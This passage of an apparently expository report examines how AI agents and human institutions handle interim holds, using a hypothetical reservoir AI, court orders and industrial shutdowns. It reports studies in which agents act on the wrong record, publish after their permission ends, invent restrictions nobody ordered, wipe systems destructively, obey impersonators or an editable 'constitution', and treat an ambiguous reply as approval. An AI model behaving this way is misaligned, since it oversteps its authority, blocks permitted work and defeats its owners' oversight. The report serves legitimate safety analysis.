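Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, also tested newer models, and some did much better. They asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as cancelling a named customer's flight reservation when two reservations matched the name. They kept the request the same and changed what the search tool returned. They ran 16 such requests five times each with every agent.

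| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents: share of runs in which they acted | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both of two matching records | 20% | 0% |
| One record, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

Acting was right only in the first row. When the tool gave a count of two, the three newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) always opened the second record and then held. Most of the earlier agents could report the count when asked, but many acted on the record in front of them anyway. More reasoning helped at least one of these, gpt-oss-120b. It opened the second record in under 10% of runs at the low effort setting and in over 90% at the high setting, where it acted wrongly in fewer than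 5%.

A written instruction to do only what the user's words authorised also helped. When the tool counted a second record, the instruction cut how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. But it also made most of them act much less often when there was only one record and nothing to ask about.

The agents are hardly to blame for the last row. Zhao and colleagues prove that if everything an agent can read is the same whether there is one matching record or two, it will act equally often in both cases until it asks somebody. If the water department's register shows only the first claim filed on a block of water, even the most careful AI will not discover the second, so the remedy is a better register. In a standard test of customer-service agents, the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the lookup returned the added customer first, earlier agents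 changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also checked the street address, they finished nearly as many tasks as with only one customer.

### Undoing an act, or doing something else

Making an act reversible should allow an agent to do more while it waits. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 13 of the earlier agents by adding a tool that could restore whatever the agent removed. Agents that had held back now acted more often. That would be acceptable if the agent then told the user about the second record while there was still time to restore the first, but of the 12 agents that acted, 11 told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A restore tool is not much of a safeguard if nobody knows there is something to restore, so the water department would do better to have the gate controller itself report every interim release to both claimants.

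*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) comes closest to testing substitutes. The agents' task was to fix bugs in a program and publish the result to a live site. The experimenter silently withdrew each agent's approval after the agent had read it. All twelve publications went through without permission when the publishing service checked only that the code was unchanged, but none did when the service rechecked the approval at the moment of publishing. In eleven of those twelve blocked cases, the agent then published to a test site instead, for which it had separate permission.

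That behaviour is sensible and close to what a waiting AI needs. But the release instructions named the test site as a fallback, so the result shows that three strong models will take a safe substitute when someone has provided it, not whether they would find one themselves. An operator who wants the AI to make small measured releases while the panel deliberates should write that option down in advance.

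In another set of 18 tasks, five models mostly completed their work after their permission had ended if nobody told them, even when they could have found out by checking. Timely notice prevented nearly all of these acts by three of the models, and fewer by the other two. Permissions can easily change during a 30-day hold, so if the panel ends an interim release on day 12, the department should tell the AI at once and also have the gate controller refuse the old order.

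### Late stops and needless ones

A blocked agent may keep trying long after it should have asked for help. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that coding agents made an average of 38.9 further tool calls after they had enough evidence that a barrier was permanent. Only 20.3% finished within ten steps, and 34.0% continued until they reached the 80-step limit. Giving them a tool for handing the problem to a human greatly reduced these extra calls, though the size of the reduction depended on the model family. It also made agents more likely to give up on faults that would have cleared by themselves.

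Agents can also invent a hold that nobody ordered. On long jobs, an agent periodically summarizes its work so that it can continue from a shorter text. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) reports that 5.0% of the summaries in one part of the study contained restrictions with no basis in what the agent had been given. Most of them followed earlier reasoning in which the agent had decided that an ordinary action required approval. The original instructions stated only that some actions need approval. A more specific sentence lowered the rate to 1.8%, and the agents still requested the approvals they needed about as often as before. An AI that waits for a month would write many such summaries, so its instructions should specify exactly which gates the hold covers and when it ends.

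Results like these vary a lot between models. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some models overestimate how often they are right and others underestimate it, and that the direction of the error can change with the subject. Replacing the model behind the reservoir AI may therefore change its threshold for asking, even if its instructions stay the same. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) found that some models also do not obey a notice to stop if the prompt tells them that they have authorisation.

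These experiments do not show whether agents that stop more often do less damage. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), a review of the field, points out that studies measure either stopping or effects outside the agent's task, never both. The tasks are also artificial, and their designers chose how many of them called for a hold. A model that errs in 40% of these tasks will not necessarily err in 40% of its work, where most requests may be ordinary.

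### Protective measures that did the damage

Benchmarks of this kind end when the agent stops. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents that kept running, and some of the agents' worst failures came from attempts to be careful. Six agents ran continuously for two weeks on separate virtual machines. Each had its own storage, an email account and access to Discord, a chat service. Each could also run commands on its machine and edit its own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, but twenty researchers could talk to the agents and tried to make them fail.

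A researcher told a fictional password to Ash, an agent owned by someone else, and later asked it to delete the email that contained the password. Ash had no tool for deleting an email. It described resetting the whole email account as a "nuclear" option, asked her to confirm, and then wiped its local email setup. Ash's owner had to reinstall everything by hand. The researcher could have protected the secret by changing the password. The reset destroyed a working system without protecting the secret, because the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

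Ash asked before it acted, which would count as a success in most of the experiments above, but it asked the wrong person. The owner, not the researcher, stood to lose from the reset, and the owner heard about it only afterwards. Asking for confirmation reduces mistakes about what someone wants, as in Heitzig and Potham's model, but it gives no protection when that person has no right to decide.

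In another case, Ash had published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them objected. Ash offered to remove his name. He rejected that and each later offer as inadequate, and Ash went on to delete names from its memory files and agree to leave the server. When its owner told it to stay, it agreed immediately. The researcher's complaint was fair, which is probably why the pressure worked. But the size of the remedy depended on how dissatisfied he said he was, and hardly at all on the harm. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding and then replied to the next person who wrote. It could not mute itself, which is another reason for the operator to impose a quarantine.

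People also overreact. When two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange of messages, their owner panicked and took one of them down. A user had been prompting them every few messages, which the owner could have discovered by muting the channel for ten minutes instead.

A proportionate hold stops the disputed action and as little else as possible. In the reservoir case, an AI that fears an unlawful release has reason to shut the canal gate, but not to cut power to the gauges or erase the release schedule. The AI should also check that the measure will work, since a destructive measure that fails leaves everyone worse off than doing nothing.

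### Who ordered the hold

Some of the orders in *Agents of Chaos* came from people who only appeared to have authority. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of Ash's owner. In the existing channel, Ash noticed that the account number was different and refused the orders. In a new private channel, where it could not see the earlier conversation, it accepted the researcher as its owner. The researcher could then have it prepare to shut down, delete its memory files and reassign administrative access.

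Another researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" and keep a link to it, but the text was in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher's later additions included a list of banned members and a "security test day". Ash removed people from the server because they were on the list, and tried to get other agents to shut down because it was the test day. Each instruction appeared to come from a rule that Ash had already accepted. A waiting AI has the same weakness if it takes its holding instructions from a shared file that one of the claimants can edit.

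Refusing every request doesn't solve the problem. In a further test, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the claim. But they checked it by asking the account the email said was compromised, then treated each other's agreement as further proof. If the owner really had lost control of the account, he would have had no way to stop them.

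Someone can also end a hold without meaning to. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes one incident in which an agent proposed to install some software and the researcher in charge replied "continué", which the researcher normally used to mean "keep talking". The agent took this as approval and started the installation at once, although an oversight agent had ordered it to stand down and had not withdrawn the order. The department can avoid this by specifying who may lift the hold and in what form, for example by requiring a signed message in which the panel's clerk names the gate.

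How strictly an AI should check an order depends on what the order would do. Perez points out that anybody may press the stop button on an escalator, because the danger is obvious and stopping is generally safe, although a needless stop can injure riders. An AI can likewise accept an order to pause for five minutes from almost anyone, if the pause harms nobody and ends by itself. If it is ordered to shut the canal for a week, it should verify the order through a line of communication that neither claimant controls, and it should never delete its records based on a message alone.

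Shapira and colleagues did not estimate how often such failures occur. The researchers were trying to cause them, the software was at an early stage, and not every failed attempt was recorded. One clear case is enough to show that a protective measure can cause the harm, but not to show how common this is in ordinary use.

### What people do with whatever is already in place

The panel members also tend to favor whatever option is already in place. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave people hypothetical choices, including how to invest an inheritance. Some participants inherited cash and chose among four investments. Others inherited money that was already mostly in one of the four. People chose an investment more often when it was the existing one, even though the options were otherwise the same. When Xiao and colleagues repeated four of the original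 scenarios in 2021, they found the effect in three.

A default, an option that takes effect unless a person chooses another, is a closely related case. In 2019, Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, with more than 73,000 participants, and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. An effect of that size means that if half of a group would choose an option when it is not the default, roughly three-quarters would choose it when it is. Results varied widely across the studies, and in two of them people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

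The true average may well be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. When Maier and colleagues corrected for this in 2022 in a larger collection of studies of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, the average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04. Defaults are only one kind of nudge in that collection, and usually one of the stronger kinds, so the correction does not apply to them directly, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the figure of 0.68.

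Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects when people took them as a recommendation or as the way things already were. A gate that has been open for a month on the orders of an AI with access to all the gauges could easily look like both. The department can make the hold look less like a recommendation by telling the panel how the AI chose it and that the choice was not a forecast, but it can do little to stop the open gate from looking like the status quo.

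These experiments show that an existing arrangement can change a choice, but nearly all of them concern one person choosing alone, often about something that affects nobody else. Nine people who argue for two days might talk each other out of the bias, or the members who favour the existing arrangement might find it easier to persuade the rest. The agenda-setter model can't show which is more likely, because in it the fall-back matters even to voters with no bias. A direct test would give many panels the same papers, assign the gate position at random and compare the rulings. Each panel would count as a single observation, so the test would need dozens of panels and several hundred people, which may be why such tests are hard to find.

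### Too many requests

A panel that rules once has time to think about the question, but the employee who supervises the AI day to day may get dozens of questions, and a more careful AI will ask more. An AI that reconsidered its gate setting every hour and asked for approval each time would send 720 requests in 30 days. Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct when they argue for asking often.

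In practice, people stop reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the way users reviewed the agent's actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Because the sample includes only reports of damage, it can't be used to estimate how often people approve harmless actions just as carelessly.

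*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. They approved a larger share of it as they gained experience, either because they had become less attentive or because the code had improved. The median time they took rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but that doesn't settle the question, since the increase could reflect a growing backlog as easily as closer reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which includes interviews with software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of trust, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline. An AI would therefore be wrong to infer its supervisor's preferences from 50 hurried approvals.

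*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a randomised experiment to test how well people judge an AI agent's requests for approval. Some participants decided on the agent's actions as they came up. When a prompt showed them an action that went beyond the task, they approved it 40.3% of the time (96 of 238). Other participants first wrote rules about what the agent could do. In the initial sample of 94 people, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less of the overreach than those who only answered prompts, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. When their rules sent an overreaching action to them for approval, they approved it 66.8% of the time. The two approval rates are not a fair comparison, because the rules had already determined which actions their writers saw, but the higher rate does not support the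 hope that a supervisor will later catch what the rules let through.

In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, having an agent ask only about actions that are hard to undo did not lead to fewer requests than a much cruder rule, which separated reading from writing. Across recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, the agent would have had to ask 1,904 times under their reversibility classes and 1,895 times under the cruder rule. In a separate set of recordings, their method covered all 29 harmful actions and the cruder rule covered 18, but all 11 of the extra ones depended on treating any visit to a web page as a possible source of leaks.

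The best way to shorten the wait at the reservoir is for the supervisor to approve a narrow range of gate positions for three days, instead of each movement. The supervisor would first see how much water each end of the range would release and how much of that the town could recover. The AI would ask again only if it needed to leave the range or when the three days were up. The experiment with user-written rules suggests that a person who sets a generous range on day 1 may never look at it again. Having the range lapse to a safe setting unless the supervisor renews it would at least make such neglect visible. Usage logs from deployed agents give some idea of how people respond to repeated prompts.

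## What the record of the courts shows about interim orders

Courts also use permissions that lapse unless renewed. US federal courts can preserve the status quo in a dispute in stages, each based on more evidence than the one before.

| Stage | What the judge has to go on | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | Often only one side's sworn account | Up to 14 days, unless the court extends it |
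| Preliminary injunction | Evidence and argument from both sides, usually at a hearing | Until judgment, unless the court ends it sooner |
| Final judgment | The full record | Permanently, subject to appeal |

A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, before the other side knows about the request. That is why it expires so soon, although Bray points out that there is nothing special about the fourteenth day. Thin evidence might justify an order for one day in one case and for a hundred days in another. An AI's operator could match the length of a hold more directly to the authority behind it. The AI alone might hold the canal gate until it reaches a duty officer, the officer might hold it for three days, and the panel might hold it until it rules.

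The stages can also merge. *The Courts of Appeals' Unlawful Injunctions* (Pleters, 2026) describes how a federal appeals court halted the Biden administration's student-debt relief plan in October 2022 with a single unsigned sentence. Three weeks later the court extended the halt, again without deciding whether the plan was lawful. Nobody answered that question until the Supreme Court took the case months later. An emergency order therefore needs both an expiry date and a requirement that whoever renews it give reasons that were not available on the first day.

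A judge's interim findings do not bind the court later. Even so, Bray warns of "lock-in", in which a judge who has publicly predicted the result finds it harder to change her mind. The reservoir panel runs the same risk if it votes on the hold in its first days. The department can reduce the risk by asking members only which losses they most want to avoid during the month, not who should win.

### The American and English tests

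In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could harm marine mammals. The Supreme Court held that a party asking for a preliminary injunction must show that

- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of equities is in its favour;
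- the order is in the public interest.

The appeals court had accepted a mere possibility of irreparable harm because the groups had a strong case. The Supreme Court rejected that standard, but Griffin (2010), in *Litigating the Contours of Constitutionality*, notes that the Court gave little guidance on how the four parts of the test fit together. The Court ruled for the Navy because it thought the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed even irreparable harm to the animals. Since then, some appeals courts have required each of the four parts separately, while others have let severe harm make up for a weaker case, provided the case raises serious questions.

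English courts demand less at the start. *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975) concerned a patent on surgical stitches that dissolve in the body. Lord Diplock, in the House of Lords, then the highest court, said that judges should not try to resolve conflicting evidence or difficult law at this stage. They should take these questions in order:

1. Is there a serious question to be tried?
2. If the claimant wins at trial, would damages make up for its losses in the meantime, and could the defendant pay them? If so, the judge should normally refuse the order.
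3. If not, and the defendant wins at trial, would the claimant's promise to pay damages make up for the defendant's losses? If so, the defendant's chance of winning is no reason to refuse the order.
4. If doubt remains, where does the balance of convenience lie? When the other factors are even, it is prudent to preserve the status quo. The strength of each side's case comes last, and counts only if one case is clearly much stronger.

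The Lords granted the order. Ethicon had not yet launched its product, so the order would not close any factories. If surgeons had come to rely on the new stitches before the trial, Cyanamid might have found it commercially impossible to take them away, even if it won.

The two tests can lead to opposite rulings in the reservoir case. Suppose the drinking-water authority's chance of winning is only 0.4. On a strict reading of *Winter*, its request for a hold fails, however serious the harm. Under *American Cyanamid*, the authority has a serious claim, and money cannot make up for a household's lack of water. The authority can also promise to pay the farmers for a lost season of ordinary crops, and as a public body it can probably raise the money. The judge would therefore hold the water. The error-cost formula favoured release because it counted the whole crop loss as irreparable. If the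 farmers grow an orchard that takes decades to replace, the promise is worth less and the judge has to weigh the balance of convenience.

### When the interim order ends the case

A judge can set the merits aside at first because a trial will follow. In *NWL v Woods* (1979), Lord Diplock explained what a judge should do when no trial will follow. Shipowners wanted to stop union officials from organising a boycott of their ship in port over the crew's pay and conditions. An order lasting until trial would have let the ship leave, and the union would have permanently lost its bargaining power. The owners would then have had little reason to continue the case.

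Lord Diplock said that a court should weigh the claimant's chance of success, as one factor among others, when the interim decision would in practice end the action and the loser's harm would be so complete that money could not compensate for it. The officials had a strong defence under the law on trade disputes, and the Lords refused the order.

The exception makes sense for judges because they have the authority to decide who is right, which an AI lacks. When an AI finds that any hold will end the dispute, as with the booking for a meeting on the eve of an election, it should seek a human decision before the date rather than study the merits more closely and so judge the case itself.

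### Ways to make a hold fairer

A party that asks for a hold may turn out to be wrong, so courts usually make it share the risk. American courts require a bond in an amount the judge considers proper, and a party wrongly restrained can generally recover no more than that. If the authority posts a bond of 3 and the farmers lose crops worth 10 because of the hold, the farmers bear the other 7. English courts normally require an undertaking, a promise to pay whatever loss the court later assesses. It requires no cash in advance and usually has no cap, but it is worthless if the party who gave it goes bankrupt.

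Bray says that federal courts often ignore the bond requirement. They can have good reason to do so. Griffin cites the argument that requiring bonds would put interim orders out of reach for most people who sue over civil rights, pollution or working conditions. A small farmer who asks for water faces the same obstacle.

An AI that imposes a hold on its own raises a further problem, since neither side has asked for the hold or promised to pay for losses it causes. The water department could give the side that benefits three days to offer such an undertaking, and have the panel reconsider the hold if that side offers none. The department should carry the risk itself if that side is poor.

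English orders commonly include "liberty to apply", which lets the parties return to the judge and ask to change the order. American judges can also change or end a preliminary injunction, and Bray notes that this is easier than changing or ending a final one. For the reservoir, the equivalent is to give the farmers a named person to contact when a heatwave arrives on day 9, and a deadline for that person to answer.

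Faster trials reduce the need for interim orders. Bray quotes an appeals judge, Stephanos Bibas, who lists three ways to speed up a case. The court can merge the trial with the interim hearing, or it can warn both sides and then treat the interim request as a request for final judgment. The parties can also agree to an early trial. Separately, a judge can remove the incentive to delay by making an interim order conditional on the party that won it pressing ahead with the case, as the US Supreme Court did in 1929.

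Finally, a court can take custody of the disputed property, which works well for money or a painting. If the property needs running, as a business does, the court can appoint a receiver, a neutral manager who operates it and collects its income until the court decides who owns it. A reservoir also needs running. If one claimant distrusts the AI, a receiver could set the gates while the AI supplied forecasts to everyone.

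### Who uses injunctions, and what happens next

Of more than 12,000 federal orders on requests for preliminary injunctions, 63% refused the request outright, according to Law Street Media's *Report Reveals High Bar for Preliminary Injunctions*. Patent owners have done better. *Signaling, Learning and Screening Prior to Trial* (Jeitschko and Kim, 2011) reports that judges granted about half of the requests in the 252 patent suits that Lanjouw and Lerner examined. The outcome also depends on the legal standard. After a new federal appeals court took over patent cases in 1982 and relaxed the test, the share of requests granted rose from roughly 40% to over 60% within a decade.

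Plaintiffs who asked for an injunction in Lanjouw and Lerner's sample tended to have about twice as much cash and similar assets as those who did not. An earlier version of their study, *Preliminary Injunctive Relief*, tested whether established firms use these requests to damage financially weaker rivals, and found the evidence consistent with this. A more innocent explanation is that preparing a request takes a lot of lawyers' time at short notice, which richer firms can afford. Either way, a hold that a party must pay to request will mostly serve parties with money. A waiting AI should consider a hold for both sides whether or not they ask.

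Researchers agree less about what happens after the ruling. Jeitschko and Kim list well-known suits that settled after an injunction. In one of them, Amazon obtained an order in 1999 against Barnes & Noble's quick checkout, lost it on appeal, and settled in 2002. Famous cases don't show how common such settlements are. Bray cites researchers, including Molly Grace Baldock in an unpublished 2024 study, who report that settlement is less frequent than people expect.

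A simplified version of Jeitschko and Kim's model shows why an order might discourage settlement and why a refusal might encourage it. The defendant knows only that the plaintiff's loss is between 40 and 120, with every figure equally likely. A trial would cost each side 10. The defendant makes one offer, which the plaintiff accepts or rejects. Before the interim ruling, both sides think the plaintiff has a 0.5 chance of winning.

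| Interim ruling | Plaintiff's chance of winning after it | Defendant's best offer | Chance of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 30 | 50% |
| Order granted | 0.8 | 42 | 31% |
| Order refused | 0.3 | 22 | 83% |

The defendant offers more after an order, but plaintiffs with large losses now expect so much from a trial that they reject the offer. An offer high enough to satisfy them would overpay everyone else. If judges grant 40% of requests, about 63% of these cases settle, compared with 50% without an interim ruling.

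Kim (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions, Settlement, and Error-Locking*, concludes from a model of this kind that a plaintiff who is wrongly denied an order tends to settle on poor terms, and no court discovers the mistake. When a judge wrongly grants an order, the case tends to go to trial, where the court can correct it. Courts that want to clear their backlog may therefore refuse too many requests. The correction is incomplete, since a trial cannot revive crops that died under a mistaken order. In Lanjouw and Lerner's model, the burden of an order can also push poor defendants to settle, so a wrongly granted order may go uncorrected too. At the reservoir, the department could guard against both problems by having the panel review any settlement reached during the hold.

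Selection effects make it very hard to test these models with court records. Judges grant orders mostly in stronger cases, which would have ended differently from weaker ones anyway. Some disputes settle before the judge rules on the request. In others, the plaintiff expects to lose and never asks for an order.

Acri (2024), in *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, shows how large that last group can be. In 2006, the US Supreme Court ended the practice of almost automatically granting permanent injunctions to patent owners who had won at trial. The case was not about preliminary injunctions, but requests for them then fell by 53.2% among companies that make products and by 48.4% among owners that only license their patents. Suppose judges used to grant 50 of every 100 requests. If the weaker half of the plaintiffs stop asking because of a stricter rule, and judges grant 40 of the remaining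 50 requests, the success rate rises from 50% to 80% even though 10 fewer plaintiffs get protection.

Comparing cases that courts assign at random to strict and lenient judges would give better evidence of an order's effects. An operator of AI systems can avoid part of the problem by logging both the disputes in which the AI imposed a hold and those in which it considered one and decided against it.

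### LaGrand: an order that arrived on the last day

Interim orders also work only if the people responsible carry them out. In 1984 Arizona sentenced two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, to death for killing a bank manager during an attempted robbery. A treaty required the authorities to tell the brothers that they could contact the German consulate, but they did not, and German officials learned of the case only in 1992. Arizona executed Karl on 24 February 1999. On the evening of 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed, Germany applied to the International Court of Justice in The Hague.

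The Court issued provisional measures the next day without a hearing. It said the United States should take all measures at its disposal to ensure that Arizona did not execute Walter LaGrand before the final decision. The federal government forwarded the order to Arizona's governor without comment, and its Solicitor General told the US Supreme Court that such orders were not binding. The Supreme Court declined to intervene. The governor rejected the state clemency board's recommendation of a 60-day reprieve, and Arizona executed LaGrand that day.

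Lawyers had long disagreed about whether interim orders were binding. The English version of the Court's Statute lets it "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French version is closer to a command. In its judgment of 27 June 2001, the Court resolved the difference by looking at the purpose of the power. The Court exists to decide disputes, and it could not do so if a party could destroy the rights in dispute while the case was pending. It therefore held that the orders bind, and that the United States had breached this one. The order had required the United States to take every available step, though not to guarantee success, and it fell short by forwarding a letter without even a plea for delay. The Court added that if Germany had claimed compensation, its own lateness and the unsettled law would have counted against it.

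The ruling settled the law but did not ensure compliance. In July 2008 the Court ordered the United States to prevent the execution of five Mexican citizens, but Texas executed one of them, José Medellín, three weeks later.

In March 1999, several officials could have delayed the execution, but it went ahead because it needed no further approval from any of them. By contrast, a gate controller that rechecks approval before each release holds the water unless someone has approved releasing it. An AI that doubts whether a late order to stop is binding should likewise pause briefly while it checks.

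### Cologne: a refusal to stop the training

Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the European Union, starting on 27 May. Users could object or make their posts private. A German consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an interim order. That court normally hears appeals, but it hears this kind of consumer suit first. It refused the order on 23 May, and the association could not appeal.

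After a summary examination, the court found no breach of European data-protection law. It held that Meta had a legitimate interest in training the models, that it could not achieve the same result by milder means, and that its interest outweighed those of the users. The judges relied partly on the fact that the posts were already public and on Meta's safeguards, which would keep direct identifiers such as names and email addresses out of the training data and give users a way to object. Ireland's data-protection authority, which supervises Meta in Europe, had also decided not to intervene. The court also rejected the association's second argument, under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts large platforms from combining personal data across services. It acknowledged, however, that there was no case law on the point and that the urgent procedure did not allow it to involve the European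 Commission.

So the judges decided mainly on which side was likely to be right about a question they knew was new. A court that later disagreed could undo some effects of their decision much more easily than others.

| Effect of the training | What a later ruling could do |
|---|---|
| Meta keeps collecting posts | Stop the collection |
| Meta holds copies of the posts | Order Meta to delete them |
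| A trained model has learned from the posts | Order Meta to delete or retrain the model, at great cost |
| Other people have downloaded the model or used its output | Very little |

Regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. But it is still difficult to reliably remove the influence of particular posts from a large model while keeping the rest. Deleting a whole model also becomes harder to order as more products depend on it.

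An irreversible effect can be minor. One person's public holiday post may have a negligible effect on a model, and Meta could not have recovered the time lost to a delay either. It had already paused these plans in June 2024 at the Irish authority's request. The refusal is defensible on those grounds. Still, a measure between stopping the training and allowing it freely would have preserved more of the final decision's effect. Meta could have kept a copy of the model from before the disputed training and a record of which posts it used. If the users won, it could return to that copy and lose only what the model had learned since. Storing the copy costs very little compared with training a model again.

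### The OpenAI logs: a hold paid for by outsiders

But keeping a copy can do harm. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They wanted records of ChatGPT's answers to see how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days after users deleted them. The publishers argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete the evidence.

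On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to erase. Because the order preserved evidence, the test in *Winter* did not apply, and nobody had to show that the balance of harm favoured the order. The order covered the free version of ChatGPT and most paid personal accounts, but not business customers on the Enterprise plan. OpenAI objected that it overrode users' privacy choices. The court refused a user's request to join the case to oppose the order, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June.

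The order kept the logs available for the court to examine later, but it took away users' ability to delete them. People who had deleted a conversation about their health or their marriage found that a copy would remain because of a case in which they had no say. OpenAI stored the data separately and limited access to a small legal and security team, which reduced the risk of a leak but could not eliminate it.

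The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs as of 26 September, and Judge Wang approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. In November she ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it included no conversations begun while the preservation order was in force. This suggests that the preservation order was wider than it needed to be, but it does not prove that the order was a mistake, because nobody knew in May which logs would matter.

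OpenAI could have kept a random sample of the deleted conversations from the first day and erased the rest. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduces part of an article, a sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples, enough for a rough estimate of how common the problem is. Under this narrower hold, the publishers would have lost some individual examples, and the judge would have had to decide whether those were worth the intrusion on everyone else.

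The reservoir dispute could produce the same problem if the panel told the AI to keep every record until the panel ruled. Those records might include hourly meter readings that reveal when each household is away. The department could instead keep daily totals for each district and let any household ask the panel's clerk to narrow the order, even if the household is not a party to the dispute.

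## What regulators' emergency suspensions show about stopping and restarting

A court normally issues an interim order only after somebody sues, but regulators can suspend an activity on their own authority, sometimes within days of an accident and before anyone knows its cause. They also have to work out how to stop a running system without causing damage and when to let it start again, practical problems that judges mostly leave to the parties.

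### When stopping is the dangerous act

Perez's example of a chemical plant shows how an abrupt halt can cause damage. While the plant runs, its equipment keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. If the operators cut the power to a reactor, the cooling pumps may stop at once while the reaction goes on producing heat, and the vessel can burst. The operators therefore shut the plant down in stages. They might stop the flow of raw material first, keep the coolant running until the reaction dies down, and then turn off the pumps. Under American law, when a federal court halts work because of an imminent danger, the employer must still be able to stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

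Much of the sequence is automatic. Sensors track conditions such as pressure, and if one crosses a threshold, a controller closes valves until the plant reaches a state its designers defined as safe. In a common design, losing power has the same effect, so a broken controller shuts the plant down instead of leaving it unprotected. This layer can fail too. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that was written to reprogram these controllers, but only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, the alarms worked, but the operators attributed the high pressure to a familiar problem with condensate in the pipes, and four workers died.

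A halted system can also become dangerous later. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off the electrical breakers in the cab, following railway instructions. The air then slowly leaked out of the brakes, and just before 1 a.m. the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

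Canada's Transportation Safety Board later found that the engineer had set seven hand brakes, but holding the train without air brakes would have taken at least 17. The locomotive also had a safety control that could have applied the brakes along the whole train when the engine lost power, but the railway had not wired it to do so. Shutting off a burning engine was reasonable, and the firefighters had no way to see that the train was standing still only because that engine was running.

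A system is therefore in a safe state only if whatever holds its hazards in check will go on working unattended for as long as the halt lasts. An operator can look for such a state in three steps:

1. List the forces that the running system keeps under control.
2. Identify what will hold each of them after the halt.
3. Work out how long that will last.

On the slope at Nantes, the force was gravity, the brakes held it, and part of their grip lasted about an hour.

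The third step is to give every safe state a time limit. Suppose the reservoir AI stops with the canal gate shut and the drinking-water intake open. The water stands 60 cm below the top of the dam, and a heavy storm raises it by 3 cm an hour, so the halted system is safe for 20 hours from the start of a storm. It can stay halted through a weekend power cut in dry weather, but a 30-day hold is far too long. The town needs either a spillway that overflows harmlessly by itself or staff who inspect the gates every few hours during storms.

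Stopping an AI also leaves unfinished commands behind. Perez lists six places where someone could halt an AI agent, from the model to the power supply, and warns that instructions already sent may still take effect. If the department stops the model at noon, the gate will still open at 3 a.m. for a release the model had already scheduled. Somebody has to cancel or confirm each pending command.

Where a system stops matters as well. On modern British trains, pulling the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations the train keeps moving, and the driver can continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely. But passengers may not know this. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and could not open the doors. About 13 of them, including children, climbed down onto the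 track. At the reservoir, a farmer who hears nothing after reporting a flooded field may force the gate himself, so the AI should acknowledge the report immediately even if it leaves the gate where it is.

After Lac-Mégantic, regulators focused on how railways leave a stopped train. Transport Canada ordered railways to secure the cabs of unattended locomotives against intruders and barred them from leaving locomotives unattended on a main track while attached to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods. The US railway regulator issued a similar order.

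### Reopening on proof or on a date

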